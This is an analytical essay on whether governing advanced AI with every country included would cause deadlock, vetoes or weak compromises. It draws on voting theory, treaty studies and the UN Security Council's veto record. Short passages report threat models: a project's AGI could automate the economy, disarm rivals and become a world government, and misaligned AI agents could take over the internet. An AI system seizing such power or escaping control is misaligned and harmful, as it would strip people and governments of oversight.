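# Deadlock, vetoes and weak compromises as costs of governing AI with every country included

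## Who might govern advanced AI, and why would the number of members matter?

Inclusive governance of AI would give every country, or all of humanity through some form of representation, a say in decisions about the most advanced AI systems. Supporters argue that people who will live with the results of a technology should have some part in directing it. Critics answer that a body with so many members would act slowly or not at all, settle for agreements too weak to matter, or be controlled by a bloc or an industry. Many of these critics would leave the decisions to one capable government or a limited group of democracies. Diplomats have had similar disputes over the United Nations, climate talks and large scientific projects. With AI, a few early decisions may also determine much of what happens later.

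### Why control over AGI could become control over much else

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work that people do, at lower cost. This definition is stricter than many others and follows *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

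Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that we should worry about who controls advanced AI. Whoever builds AGI has to decide what it should aim at and whose instructions it should follow. Developers write these decisions down in a constitution or model specification, which the project's board can change by default. The board therefore controls how the systems and their successors behave. If AGI can do AI research, it may help make better AI, which speeds up the research again in an intelligence explosion. A large enough explosion might let the project automate nearly the whole economy, quickly raise an army, disarm other powers and stop anyone else from building a rival system. The project would then be a world government in fact, whatever its founders had intended, and would hand power back only if it chose to.

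Any of these steps could fail. The argument assumes that developers can make AGI follow its specification. Forethought concedes that it also depends on how fast progress runs, how long it lasts and how far the project can manage without outside suppliers. Other countries could threaten war or withhold parts for chipmaking, and a private company's own government could seize it. There is some evidence on speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), dates a drastic acceleration to about the summer of 2026 and attributes it mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Nobody knows whether the gains will concentrate in one project.

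### Four arrangements

The arrangement closest to the present leaves development to private firms under government regulation. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) defends a version in which people, funds and governments worldwide may buy shares in the companies. He argues that this would include more people than nationalisation would, since a project owned by the United States excludes 95.8% of the world's population. He estimates that the Gini coefficient of ownership, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 for a single owner, would be about 0.96 for a US national project and perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. The gap is not large, and Bostrom grants that people in poor countries would have very little influence under his scheme.

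Some leaders of AI firms doubt that firms should make the final decisions about AI. Amodei has named AI companies themselves as a risk because they control the data centres, train the models and can influence tens or hundreds of millions of users, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He has since set out principles for legislation on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and observes that Amodei wants to slow the AI race while running the company that is winning it.

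A single government could instead run AI development itself. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines the extreme form, one American project under direct government control. It suggests that the Defense Production Act might provide the legal power, because the act lets the executive compel companies to accept defence contracts. A government can also decide for everyone else without owning the project. On 12 June 2026, after a US export-control decision, Anthropic switched off its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Dutch and other European users abruptly lost access, and the Dutch state secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed to parliament that Europeans had no say in the decision and no way to appeal it.

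A coalition of democracies is a limited group of democratic states that governs advanced AI together and may admit others later. Forethought favours one, arguing that several governments would check each other while the United States might still agree to join. OpenAI and Amodei have made similar but looser proposals. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, reported that OpenAI has called for an American-led coalition to coordinate AI standards. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. A further step would be to try to bring in authoritarian governments.

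The remaining arrangement is a body open to all states. On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers of 21 countries, with the European Commission, asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. The proposal therefore began without the two countries that dominate AI development. A body could also include people without going through their governments. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be separate from both labs and states.

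Forethought judges that a UN project would have more legitimacy than a coalition and a better chance of including China. It also judges that a UN project would be less feasible, involve more concessions to authoritarian countries and be more exposed to stalemate in the Security Council. Forethought prefers the coalition, and its claim about stalemate concerns only the Security Council's voting rule.

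### Who belongs, and how they vote

A global body's membership and its voting rules are separate choices, though arguments about such bodies often conflate them. In the United Nations, for example, every member state sits in the General Assembly, which decides by majority. The Security Council has only 15 members, yet any of the five permanent ones can block a substantive decision. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal literature review, reports that in the decades after the Second World War around 45% of international organisations used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting. Unanimity was more common in smaller organisations and in those concerned with security. An example with ten countries covers most of this variety, which the legal scholar Eric Posner calls "bewildering" in *Voting rules in international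 organizations*.

Suppose the ten countries want to set the number of weeks outside experts must test a new AI model before its developer may release it. No rule exists yet, so the fallback if they decide nothing is zero weeks. Seven countries would accept any period up to twelve weeks, two would accept up to six, and the tenth, home to the largest developers, would accept up to two. Each prefers some testing to none and votes for any period within its limit.

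| Voting rule | What adoption takes | Longest period that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | More than half the votes: 6 of 10 | 12 weeks |
| Qualified majority of two thirds | A set share above one half: 7 of 10 | 12 weeks |
| Qualified majority of three quarters | 8 of 10 | 6 weeks |
| Unanimity | Every member votes in favour | 2 weeks |
| Consensus | No vote, and no member states a formal objection | 2 to 12 weeks |
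| Simple majority, with a veto for the tenth country | 6 of 10, and the tenth does not stop it | 2 weeks |
| Weighted voting, two thirds | 67 of 100 votes | 6 weeks |
| Weighted voting, three quarters | 75 of 100 votes | 2 weeks |

Consensus gives a range of results because the outcome depends on which countries are willing to object openly. The tenth country may dislike six weeks but keep quiet because objecting would lose it goodwill. If the two countries in the middle also keep quiet, twelve weeks is adopted.

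Weighted voting gives members different numbers of votes, for example by money invested or by population. In the table, the tenth country holds 28 votes and each of the others holds 8. The seven keenest countries then have 56 votes, enough for a simple majority but not for two thirds. All nine countries with 8 votes have 72 together, which passes a two-thirds rule but fails a three-quarters rule. Under a three-quarters rule, the tenth country can therefore block anything by itself, even though no treaty mentions a veto. Forethought notes a similar case at the International Monetary Fund, where amendments need 85% of the votes and the United States alone holds enough to block them.

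If the group keeps unanimity but drops the tenth country, the other nine can agree on six weeks, three times as long as before. But their rule would not cover the largest developers, which were the main reason for having it. Adding ninety members instead would create ninety new vetoes under unanimity and none under majority rule.

A country that might lose a vote has good reason to want a high required majority. Posner and his co-author Al Sykes, whose work Forethought summarises, describe a trade-off between two costs. Raising the required majority increases decision costs, because more states must agree, but reduces exploitation costs, because fewer states can be outvoted on something that harms them. Requiring unanimity therefore makes it easy to persuade states to join but hard to get anything done once they have.

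### The costs that critics allege

The simplest complaint is that decisions, even good ones, come late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likens political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who needs a day to say hello to another tree. The comparison fits national legislatures as well as the UN. Bostrom warns that many international organisations are slow, and that just negotiating the creation of a fully inclusive one could take a long time.

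Deadlock means that no proposal can pass, even though most members want some change. In the example, a unanimity rule would lead to deadlock if the tenth country refused testing of any length, or if the seven keen countries rejected two weeks as insultingly short. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress towards global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. The harm deadlock does depends on what happens by default when members fail to agree. Today, AI development continues. If a treaty already barred the release of certain models without approval, a failure to agree would keep those models from being released.

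A weak compromise, or lowest-common-denominator outcome, is an agreement no stronger than its least willing member will accept, such as the agreement on two weeks of testing. It can be worth having, because two weeks is more than none, but it can also relieve governments of the pressure to do more.

Capture differs from all of these problems because a captured institution may be quick, decisive and strict. Some state, bloc or industry controls its decisions and uses them for purposes other than the institution's own. Fixing one problem can therefore worsen another. If the ten countries abolish every veto, they remove a source of deadlock, but any six that vote together can then run the body for their own benefit.

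### Three kinds of decision

How much deadlock, vetoes and weak compromises matter depends on what the members are deciding. Safety rules, such as testing standards, incident reporting and bans on particular uses, need to cover many countries because a developer can move to one that hasn't adopted them. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that at the Security Council meeting in September 2026, Amodei proposed narrow agreements that all countries can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with common testing standards and ways to verify commitments. States can adopt such rules piece by piece and revise them later, so some delay is bearable, though perhaps not much. Amodei also fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

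Running a development project or handling an emergency requires decisions within days or hours. Someone must buy chips, choose which training run to start, and shut down a system that has begun to attack other computers. An assembly of nearly 200 delegations could not make these decisions by debate, and even a committee of ten would struggle. A body of any size would probably have to authorise an executive to act in advance of such decisions and review its conduct afterwards. Forethought's plan, which weights votes on the model of the satellite organisation Intelsat, requires a simple majority for most decisions and two-thirds for major ones, such as when to deploy a model.

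Other decisions have long-lasting effects, such as what values AI should serve, how countries share the wealth it creates, and who may claim resources in space. There is less reason to rush these, because a mistake could be very hard to undo and most of the people it affects are not yet born. Forethought suggests that a first AGI project should run under an explicitly interim arrangement, with a date for renegotiation. But urgent decisions can settle these long-term questions early. Engineers who need a model specification this month will write some set of values into it, and if the system then becomes powerful enough, those values may persist whatever later conferences decide.

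A critic who points to a slow or blocked international body therefore still has to show what caused the delay or deadlock. The cause may have been the number of members, the voting rule, or a conflict of interests that would also have existed in a smaller group. The question is how much delay, deadlock, weak compromise and capture come from including every country, and for which decisions the benefits of inclusion outweigh those problems.

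## Why should more members and more vetoes weaken agreements, and do they?

If states decide independently, a unanimity rule makes agreement less likely as membership grows. Suppose each state has a 95% chance of accepting a draft AI rule. The chance that all accept is 63% (0.95⁹) for nine states, but about 0.005% (0.95¹⁹³), or one in 20,000, for the 193 members of the United Nations. For the draft to have an even chance of passing among all 193, each would need a 99.6% chance of accepting it.

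Real bodies do better than this because states rarely decide separately. Many follow a regional bloc, an ally or a lender. If the 193 states fell into ten blocs whose members always voted alike, the chance of unanimity would be 60%, close to the figure for nine separate states. Diplomats also negotiate before they vote and keep rewriting the text for governments that threaten to refuse it, so by the time of the vote each state may be almost certain to accept. But the rewriting weakens the agreement by removing content, so the calculation leaves out much of the harm that unanimity does.

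Under majority rule, the same numbers make the larger body more likely to adopt the draft. If adoption takes two thirds of the votes, nine states adopt it more than 99.9% of the time. With 193 states, 65 would have to refuse it and only about ten are likely to, so failure is almost impossible. The calculation is an argument against giving every member a veto, but it gives no reason to keep the membership small.

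### The least willing state

In 1980, the political scientist Arild Underdal described what he called the law of the least ambitious program, which Hovi and Sprinz (2006) summarise in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*. If an arrangement needs the consent of every significant party, and the parties judge it only on its own merits, it will go no further than the least enthusiastic party accepts. Underdal assumes that governments weigh the expected consequences of each option and care only about their own gains. He grants that arguments, political pressure and side payments, which can amount to buying votes, sometimes move a reluctant government. But a state that wants no agreement can wait, while the others have to persuade it.

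In a simple example, five states negotiate a common percentage cut in some risky activity, such as the computing power companies use to train the largest AI models. Their preferred cuts are 10, 20, 40, 50 and 60 percent. If they fail to agree, the cut is 0. Of any two outcomes, each state prefers the one closer to its own figure.

Under majority rule, five states that want cuts of 10, 20, 40, 50 and 60 choose 40. The states that want 40, 50 and 60 prefer it to any smaller cut, and the states that want 10, 20 and 40 prefer it to any larger one. Under unanimity, the state that wants 10 can hold out for 10, since all the others would rather have that than nothing. But it would accept 19 if the only alternative were no cut at all, because 19 is nine points from what it wants and zero is ten points away. If the other four can convince it that their offer is final, they get nearly 20. Unanimity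 thus gives a cut between 10 and 20, at best half of what the majority chooses.

The 40% cut chosen by majority vote may make majority rule look more effective than it is, because a state that loses an international vote can often leave. Suppose the state that wants a 10% cut accounts for 60% of the activity and each of the other four for 10%. If that state and the one that wants a 20% cut both leave, the remaining three cut their own activity by 40%, which reduces the world total by only 12%. If all five had agreed to a 19% cut, the total would have fallen by 19%.

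Underdal later added that only pivotal parties, those an agreement cannot do without, hold a real veto. Which states are pivotal depends on the problem. Hovi and Sprinz note that even a superpower may not be pivotal, since the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases entered into force after the United States had repudiated it. For rules on the most advanced AI, the pivotal states are presumably the few that host the leading developers or control the supply of chips. Most of the UN's 193 members could refuse such an agreement without doing it much damage, but the United States could not. Nearly every proposed coalition of democracies would include the United States, so a smaller group would still have one of the vetoes that matter most.

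### Veto players and the joint-decision trap

George Tsebelis, who studies political institutions, generalised the idea of a pivotal party. He uses the term "veto player" for any person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Adding a veto player can shrink the set of changes that all veto players prefer to the status quo, or leave it the same, but cannot enlarge it. More vetoes therefore never make change easier, and how much harder they make it depends on what the new veto players want.

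In the example of the five states, adding a sixth that wants a cut of 30 makes no difference, because it prefers every cut between 0 and 20 to no cut. Adding one that wants a cut of 4 instead lowers the largest cut that all six would accept from nearly 20 to nearly 8. Under unanimity, one government with extreme views can weaken an agreement more than a hundred moderate ones. A body of all countries is more likely to contain such a government, which is a better reason to expect trouble than the number of delegations itself.

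Underdal's law expects parties with no agreement to reach a weak one, while Tsebelis's theory expects an existing policy, weak or strong, to last. Who controls the agenda also matters, because a veto player that writes the proposals can pick its favourite from those the others would accept.

In 1988 the German scholar Fritz Scharpf compared West Germany, where the federal government often needed the consent of the provinces, with the European Community. In both, central decisions depended directly on the member governments, which had to agree unanimously or nearly so. Scharpf worried that this kept policies in force too long. When circumstances change, a policy that once suited everyone may come to suit only a few, yet it stays in force as long as a single government prefers it to the proposed replacement. Members may also have given up their power to act alone, so they cannot fix the problem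 separately either. Scharpf called this the joint-decision trap. Hovi and Sprinz mention France's continued support for farming subsidies as a case of one keen member keeping an old measure in place. A global safety test written for one generation of AI models could also stay in force after it stopped being suitable if every change to it needed unanimous consent.

### The cost of being outvoted

These arguments all count against unanimity, yet states keep choosing it. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained why in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Posner and Sykes apply much the same reasoning to international bodies in their trade-off between decision costs and exploitation costs.

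Suppose a proposal needs k votes from a group of N members. The cost of deciding, D(k), rises with k, and steeply near unanimity, because the last few members can demand large concessions for their consent. The cost of being outvoted, E(k), falls as k rises and reaches zero when k equals N, because every member then has a veto. The best rule is the k that minimizes D(k) + E(k). The group should keep raising the required majority until one more vote would add more to the cost of deciding than it would remove from the cost of being outvoted.

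The share of votes needed to pass a decision should be high when the decision could ruin the losers and low when it is routine or urgent. Adding members makes any given share harder to assemble, which is a reason for a large body to require a smaller share.

Buchanan and Tullock thought that people might unanimously agree to make later decisions by less than unanimity. Someone choosing a rule for many future votes cannot know which of them he will lose, so he has reason to choose the rule that works best on average. Governments choosing a rule for AI can better predict which side they will be on. The United States can guess that other countries will often want to restrain it, and a country without AI developers can guess that it will be among those seeking restraint. Governments are therefore less likely to agree on a voting threshold than people who cannot foresee their own interests.

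The model also treats a member with a veto as safe, but a veto protects it only from decisions the group makes. The member can still be hurt when the group fails to decide. If an untested AI system from abroad disables a country's hospitals, that country's right to block a testing rule does not help it.

### Where the law of the least ambitious program fails

Hovi and Sprinz accept that Underdal's law fits many cases, but they identify four limits. The simplest is that many bodies don't require unanimity. In a database of international environmental regimes, unanimity or consensus made up 47% of the decision rules laid down in treaties, but 79% of the rules members used in practice. The law therefore applies more widely than the treaty texts suggest. The climate talks, whose members have never adopted the voting rule in their draft rule 42, also work by consensus. Changing the rule can change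 the result. In the late 1980s, European Community members negotiating under unanimity stalled over requiring catalytic converters in small cars. After they switched to majority voting, they agreed on an ambitious standard.

Underdal's law is also limited by its assumption that if talks fail, each state goes its own way. Often an existing arrangement continues instead, and the states that favour it can use the veto to keep it. Under the convention on trade in endangered species, banning commerce in a species takes a two-thirds majority, and so does lifting the ban. Just over a third of the members can therefore block a ban, or keep one in place once it has been adopted. Similarly, any permanent member of the Security Council could have blocked the UN sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once they were in force, any permanent member could block their removal.

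A veto can also preserve an ambitious status quo. In 1996 and 1997, a group of governments led by the United Kingdom tried to reduce the powers of the European Court of Justice. Among other things, they wanted to limit a state's liability for breaking Community law to grave and obvious cases. Theirs was the least ambitious program, but changing the treaties required unanimity, so it failed. Even the most ambitious proposal can win under unanimity if it is the only one that everyone prefers to what would happen without a deal.

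Finally, the order of voting can change the outcome even when the states and their vetoes stay the same. Suppose the five states will vote on two proposals, cuts of 10 and 18, and will make no cut if both fail. If they vote on 18 first, the most reluctant state vetoes it, knowing that the others will then accept 10. If they vote on 10 first, a keener state vetoes it, knowing that the most reluctant one will then accept 18 rather than no cut.

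Reluctant governments sometimes give way without any of this. In the 1980s, European governments negotiated a directive on pollution from large combustion plants under a unanimity rule, and the United Kingdom was the least willing to agree. Other governments compensated its allies until it stood alone, and then it conceded. Such pressure is easier to apply in a body like the EU, whose members deal with each other on many subjects and expect to continue.

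### Deadlock under permission and under prohibition

For AI, the fallback could be almost anything. Suppose a treaty already bans the risky activity completely, so the five states start from a cut of 100 and must agree on how far to relax it. The state that wants 60 is now 40 points from what it wants, so it will accept any cut above 20. But it can hold out for 60, because all the others prefer that to a total ban. The states' preferences are the same in both columns below.

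| Voting rule | Cut if the fallback is 0 (no limits) | Cut if the fallback is 100 (total ban) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 40 | 40 |
| Unanimity, most reluctant state makes the final offer | 10 | Just over 20 |
| Unanimity, keenest state makes the final offer | Just under 20 | 60 |

Under unanimity, every result in the right-hand column is stricter than every result in the middle one. Majority rule gives 40 whatever the fallback.

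If the five states fail to agree, the fallback stands, so deadlock permits everything if the fallback is permission and forbids everything if it is a ban. If all 193 UN members must approve each release, the chance that a given model is approved is the 0.005% from the opening calculation.

A prohibition would stop harmless and useful systems along with dangerous ones, and any member with a veto could demand favours in return for approving a model. It works only where someone can detect and punish violations. AI systems are currently allowed by default, so states would first have to decide to introduce the prohibition. Underdal's law would apply to that decision, and reluctant states would hold the advantage until it passed.

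### Do organisations decide more when members give up vetoes?

If these theories are right, organisations should produce more decisions as they move away from unanimity. Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-making in international organizations*, tested this on a stratified random sample of 30 organisations, half global and half regional. They counted the decisions each organisation's main body took every year from 1980 to 2011. The EU takes hundreds of decisions a year and the International Whaling Commission about a dozen, so they compared each organisation with its own past, using an index on which 1 means no change in output. They also scored how far each organisation's rules let members decide without everyone's consent.

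Organisations that moved towards majority voting became more productive in the long run. A rise in the voting score from 0.12 to 0.37, roughly the gap between a low-scoring organisation and a high-scoring one, was associated with a 0.14 rise in the index. The index is logarithmic, so this does not mean 14% more decisions. For example, the Lisbon Treaty of 2009 raised the EU's voting score from 0.22 to 0.27. The statistical model implied a rise of 0.05 in the index, and the actual rise from 2010 to 2011 was 0.04, or about 120 more decisions.

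The number of members had no significant effect in the main analysis. The effect was negative in one alternative version and positive in another, which suggests that it is small or that these data cannot measure it precisely. This fits Tsebelis's account better than the claim that large bodies cannot decide. But the analysis follows each organisation as its membership changes, and none in the sample grew from 9 members to 193, so it is weak evidence about an increase of that size.

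The result for voting rules has weaknesses too. It loses statistical significance without adjustments for events that affect all organisations in a given year, or for lasting differences between organisations. In organisations that had relied on consensus, a shift towards majority voting was even associated with a short-term fall in output. The number of decisions is also a poor measure of their worth, since an organisation that passes fifty routine resolutions scores higher than one that concludes a single demanding treaty.

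Sommerer and colleagues also studied what happens when organisations let in outsiders such as charities, businesses and scientific experts. A large increase in outsiders' access went with a fall of 0.17 in the long-term index where the voting rules were closest to unanimity, and a rise of 0.24 where majority voting was most extensive. The researchers reason that outsiders bring expertise and support, but that a single veto can undo what outsiders contribute. Anyone who wants global AI governance to include people as well as governments therefore has another reason to care about the voting rule.

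### Are wider agreements shallower?

Researchers often assume that an agreement can have many members or demanding terms, but not both, and they call this a trade-off between breadth and depth. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traces the assumption to models in which every member must adopt the same policy. In one such model, eleven states, ranked from the keenest to cut pollution to the most reluctant, vote by majority on a common pollution level. If all eleven belong, they adopt the level the sixth state prefers. If only the five keenest belong, they adopt the stricter level the third state prefers. Excluding the reluctant states deepens the agreement in this model even though no state has a veto, because it changes which member is the median.

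Gilligan then lets each state have its own target. One state proposes an agreement and has to offer each of the others just enough to make joining and complying worthwhile. In his numerical example, adding the most reluctant state makes the treaty deeper. Without an agreement, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. If the first four make a treaty alone, the proposer emits 0.47, its three partners emit 0.33 each, and the fifth state still emits 2, for a total of 3.47. If the fifth joins, it cuts its emissions to 1.34. The three partners then gain more from the treaty, so the proposer can ask more of them, and they cut their emissions to 0.11 each. The proposer's own emissions rise slightly, to 0.51, but the total falls to 2.18.

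The example leaves out free-riding, the main temptation in such agreements. The fifth state would be slightly better off outside, where it could pollute freely while benefiting from the others' restraint. Gilligan rules this out by assuming that if any invited state refuses, there is no treaty in that round and bargaining starts again, though he acknowledges that real treaties rarely work this way. Under other assumptions, the trade-off between breadth and depth can return. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* presents a model in which broad agreements are shallower and shorter-lived than narrow ones.

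Gilligan's argument helps to explain why governments approached membership of the International Monetary Fund and the euro differently. The IMF opened in 1946 with 39 members, about 89% of the world's market economies, and its founders had made little effort to keep out less committed countries. The euro, by contrast, meant a single money supply, and European governments argued at length over whether the most committed countries should go ahead without the rest.

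Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, looked for the trade-off in 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. They recorded which features each text contained and counted how many countries had ratified it by 2006, adjusting for how long it had been open for ratification. The table gives the estimated effect of each feature on ratification, holding the others constant.

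| Feature of the treaty | Change in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% |
| Monitoring | No significant effect |
| Enforcement | No significant effect |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% |
| Assistance for all members | +79% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% |

Precise targets put countries off, as the trade-off implies, but monitoring and enforcement did not. Assistance to developing countries was associated with about seven and a half times as many ratifications. That probably overstates the effect of the money, because negotiators are most likely to offer assistance in treaties that need developing countries to join. In a further check, treaties that gave every member a veto attracted no more countries than the others, even though the protection of a veto is supposed to make states more willing to join.

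Two things limit what we can conclude from this. Many of the enforcement provisions may have been too weak to deter countries, and the researchers could record only whether a treaty had them. More seriously, the study begins after negotiations end. If negotiators had already removed everything a reluctant government disliked, that government would readily ratify, and the concessions made to win its consent would not appear in the data. Bernauer and colleagues say that they probably underestimate how much specific obligations deter countries, and that the trade-off may well exist at the bargaining stage. Their results are good evidence that countries will join treaties with monitoring, but they give us little reason to expect a universal negotiation to produce strict treaties.

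*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge, 2021) estimates how much more two countries traded when both belonged to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) or its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO). Each institution increased trade most when it had the fewest members, and the effect shrank as more joined, until it was no longer statistically significant.

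Bearce and colleagues blame the requirement for consensus. It kept members from banning new forms of protection that replaced tariffs, and under the GATT it let a country that lost a dispute block the ruling against it. Under the WTO, a ruling stood unless every member rejected it, but appointing appeal judges still required consensus. By December 2019 the United States had blocked so many appointments that the court had one judge and needed three. The United States could have done the same in a small organisation with the same rule.

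The decline may have another cause. Tariffs were very high after the Second World War, so the early members had easy cuts to make, as Bearce and colleagues themselves note. Membership grew as those opportunities ran out, which makes it hard to separate the effect of size from that of age. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off affects the first agreement among a large group, whose members want very different things, and they expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements. AI has no first agreement yet, so if they are right, a first agreement among many countries would face the trade-off.

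### Breadth and depth in AI governance

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, applied the trade-off to AI well before the current proposals, comparing a single powerful institution with a patchwork of smaller ones. They argued that a central body is useful because it can hold its members to one consistent policy, but that governments have more reason to stay out as its authority grows. Such a body would probably have to "restrict membership to have teeth, or lose its teeth to have wide participation". They thought the problem was especially serious for AI because the leading states had the most to lose from regulation and had already resisted limits on other technologies, such as cyberweapons.

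Cihon and colleagues take their evidence on speed from trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to negotiate a 26% cut in tariffs. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986 and had 125 parties, took 91 months to reach a 38% cut. The comparison exaggerates the effect of adding countries, because the later talks also covered services and intellectual property and created the WTO. Cihon and colleagues give two further reasons why talks on new technologies can be slow. A few states may have far more at stake than the rest, or governments may know much less than the companies do. Both problems would remain in a smaller group. A coalition led by the United States would still have one member with most of the developers, and its officials would still depend on those developers for information.

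Their example of lost depth is the Paris Agreement on climate change. Negotiators kept its legal obligations few so that the American president could join without asking the Senate. Here too the concession went to one powerful country. Any serious coalition would have wanted that country as a member, so the concession would have been needed even if a hundred smaller states had been left out.

Cihon and colleagues see some promise in splitting a subject into separate agreements. For military AI, states might sign separate treaties on testing standards, liability and permitted uses, so that a powerful country that rejects one could still join the others. This would give up some of the consistency that makes a central body attractive. It would also let members commit to different degrees, as Gilligan's model does, but through their choice of treaties instead of through different targets.

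How much commitments can vary between countries depends on the decision. Countries can contribute different amounts to a common research fund or accept different limits on computing power, and poorer ones can receive help in return for joining. A reluctant member then need not weaken what the others do. A minimum safety test is harder to vary, because developers can move to wherever the test is easiest. If many countries build one AGI system together, they have to write one specification for its behaviour, and each new member with a veto and different values can narrow what they can agree on.

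## What does the Security Council's record show?

Forethought warns that a UN project to develop AGI could end in stalemate, and it has the Security Council's veto in mind. The Council's decisions can bind every UN member, and its voting records since 1946 provide plenty of evidence about the effects of vetoes. But only five powerful states hold a veto, so the effects may differ in a body that gives every country a say.

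### Why states accepted the veto

The Security Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten others that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. A resolution passes if it gets at least nine of the 15 votes and no permanent member votes against it. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution can abstain without blocking it. Nobody can veto a procedural decision, such as sending a blocked question to the General Assembly.

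The UN's founders chose this rule partly to avoid deadlock. In the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, any member of the governing council could block action. *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by the research organisation Security Council Report, says this led to gridlock. The League also faltered without the United States, which never joined. At Yalta in February 1945, the American, British and Soviet governments agreed on a council in which only the permanent members would have a veto.

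Many smaller countries objected when the founding conference met in San Francisco later that year. They argued that the veto violated the equality of sovereign states, and that naming the permanent members in the Charter would stop the UN from adapting as power shifted. The four governments sponsoring the conference answered in a joint statement that, as the world then stood, it was unreasonable to ask a permanent member to carry out a decision it had not agreed to. Tom Connally, a US senator, told the delegates that if they went home and reported defeating the veto, they would also have to report tearing up the Charter, and then tore up his own copy.

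Posner and Sykes's two costs help explain the bargain. Enforcement might require the great powers to send their own armies, so they wanted complete protection against being outvoted. The other countries gave up the veto they had had under the League's rule, and in return got an organisation that the great powers would join.

### The count

From the UN's founding to the end of 2025, permanent members cast 320 vetoes on 264 draft resolutions and amendments. A permanent member's negative vote counts as a veto only if the draft would otherwise have passed, which requires at least nine votes in favor.

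The table combines totals from Security Council Report with the individual votes listed in *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025) by SCProcedure, a website that updates a standard handbook on the Council.

| Period | Soviet Union/Russia | United States | United Kingdom | China | France | All vetoes | Vetoes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–1989 | 114 | 67 | 30 | 3 | 18 | 233 | 5.3 |
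| 1990–2014 | 11 | 16 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 36 | 1.4 |
| 2015–2024 | 28 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 47 | 4.7 |
| 2025 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total to end of 2025 | 155 | 94 | 30 | 21 | 18 | 320 | 4 |

The country figures add up to 318. The other two vetoes were cast in 1953 and 1996, at private meetings on the choice of a Secretary-General, and the official records do not name the countries that cast them.

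Between 2015 and 2024, permanent members cast vetoes more than three times as often as in the previous 25 years, and almost as often as during the Cold War. The civil war in Syria accounts for much of the rise, since 14 of the 37 drafts vetoed in that decade were about it. Even without Syria, the number of vetoed drafts per year roughly doubled.

At least five more vetoes followed in 2026, bringing the total to at least 325 vetoes on 267 drafts. In April, China and Russia vetoed a draft demanding that Iran stop attacking ships in the Strait of Hormuz. According to UN News' *Russia and China veto resolution on Strait of Hormuz*, Russia's ambassador complained that the text blamed Iran alone and left out American and Israeli attacks. On 17 September, the same two countries vetoed an extension for a panel of experts monitoring sanctions on Iran, nine days before its mandate was due to end (Anadolu,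 *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). Each draft had 11 votes in favour. The fifth veto, on 30 October, ended a 35-year mission.

### How the Western Sahara mission ended

Western Sahara is a former Spanish colony. Morocco controls most of it, and the Polisario Front is fighting for the territory's independence. After a ceasefire in 1991, the UN sent a mission called MINURSO to monitor the truce and organise a referendum on the territory's future. The two sides never agreed on who could vote, so the referendum did not take place. The ceasefire collapsed in 2020.

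In October 2025 the Council renewed the mission's mandate for a year in a resolution that took Morocco's plan for autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty as the basis for negotiations. Eleven members voted for the resolution and none against. China, Russia and Pakistan abstained, and Algeria did not take part in the vote (United Nations, 2025).

A year later the United States proposed a much bigger change. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the American draft would have ended the peacekeeping mission on 30 April 2027 and replaced it with a political mission that would not prepare a referendum. It would also have declared autonomy under Morocco the only feasible solution. Eleven members voted for it, but Russia vetoed it, arguing that it pushed aside the Sahrawi people's right to self-determination.

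The Council then voted on a Russian draft that would have extended the existing mandate to 31 October 2027. Three members voted for it, the United States voted against it and 11 abstained, according to Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026). The draft was six votes short of the nine it needed, so the American vote made no difference, although some reports called it a second veto, among them allAfrica's *U.S. and Russia Block Competing UN Resolutions On Western Sahara* (2026). Other members may have abstained because they expected the United States to veto the draft if it got enough votes, but the result can't confirm that.

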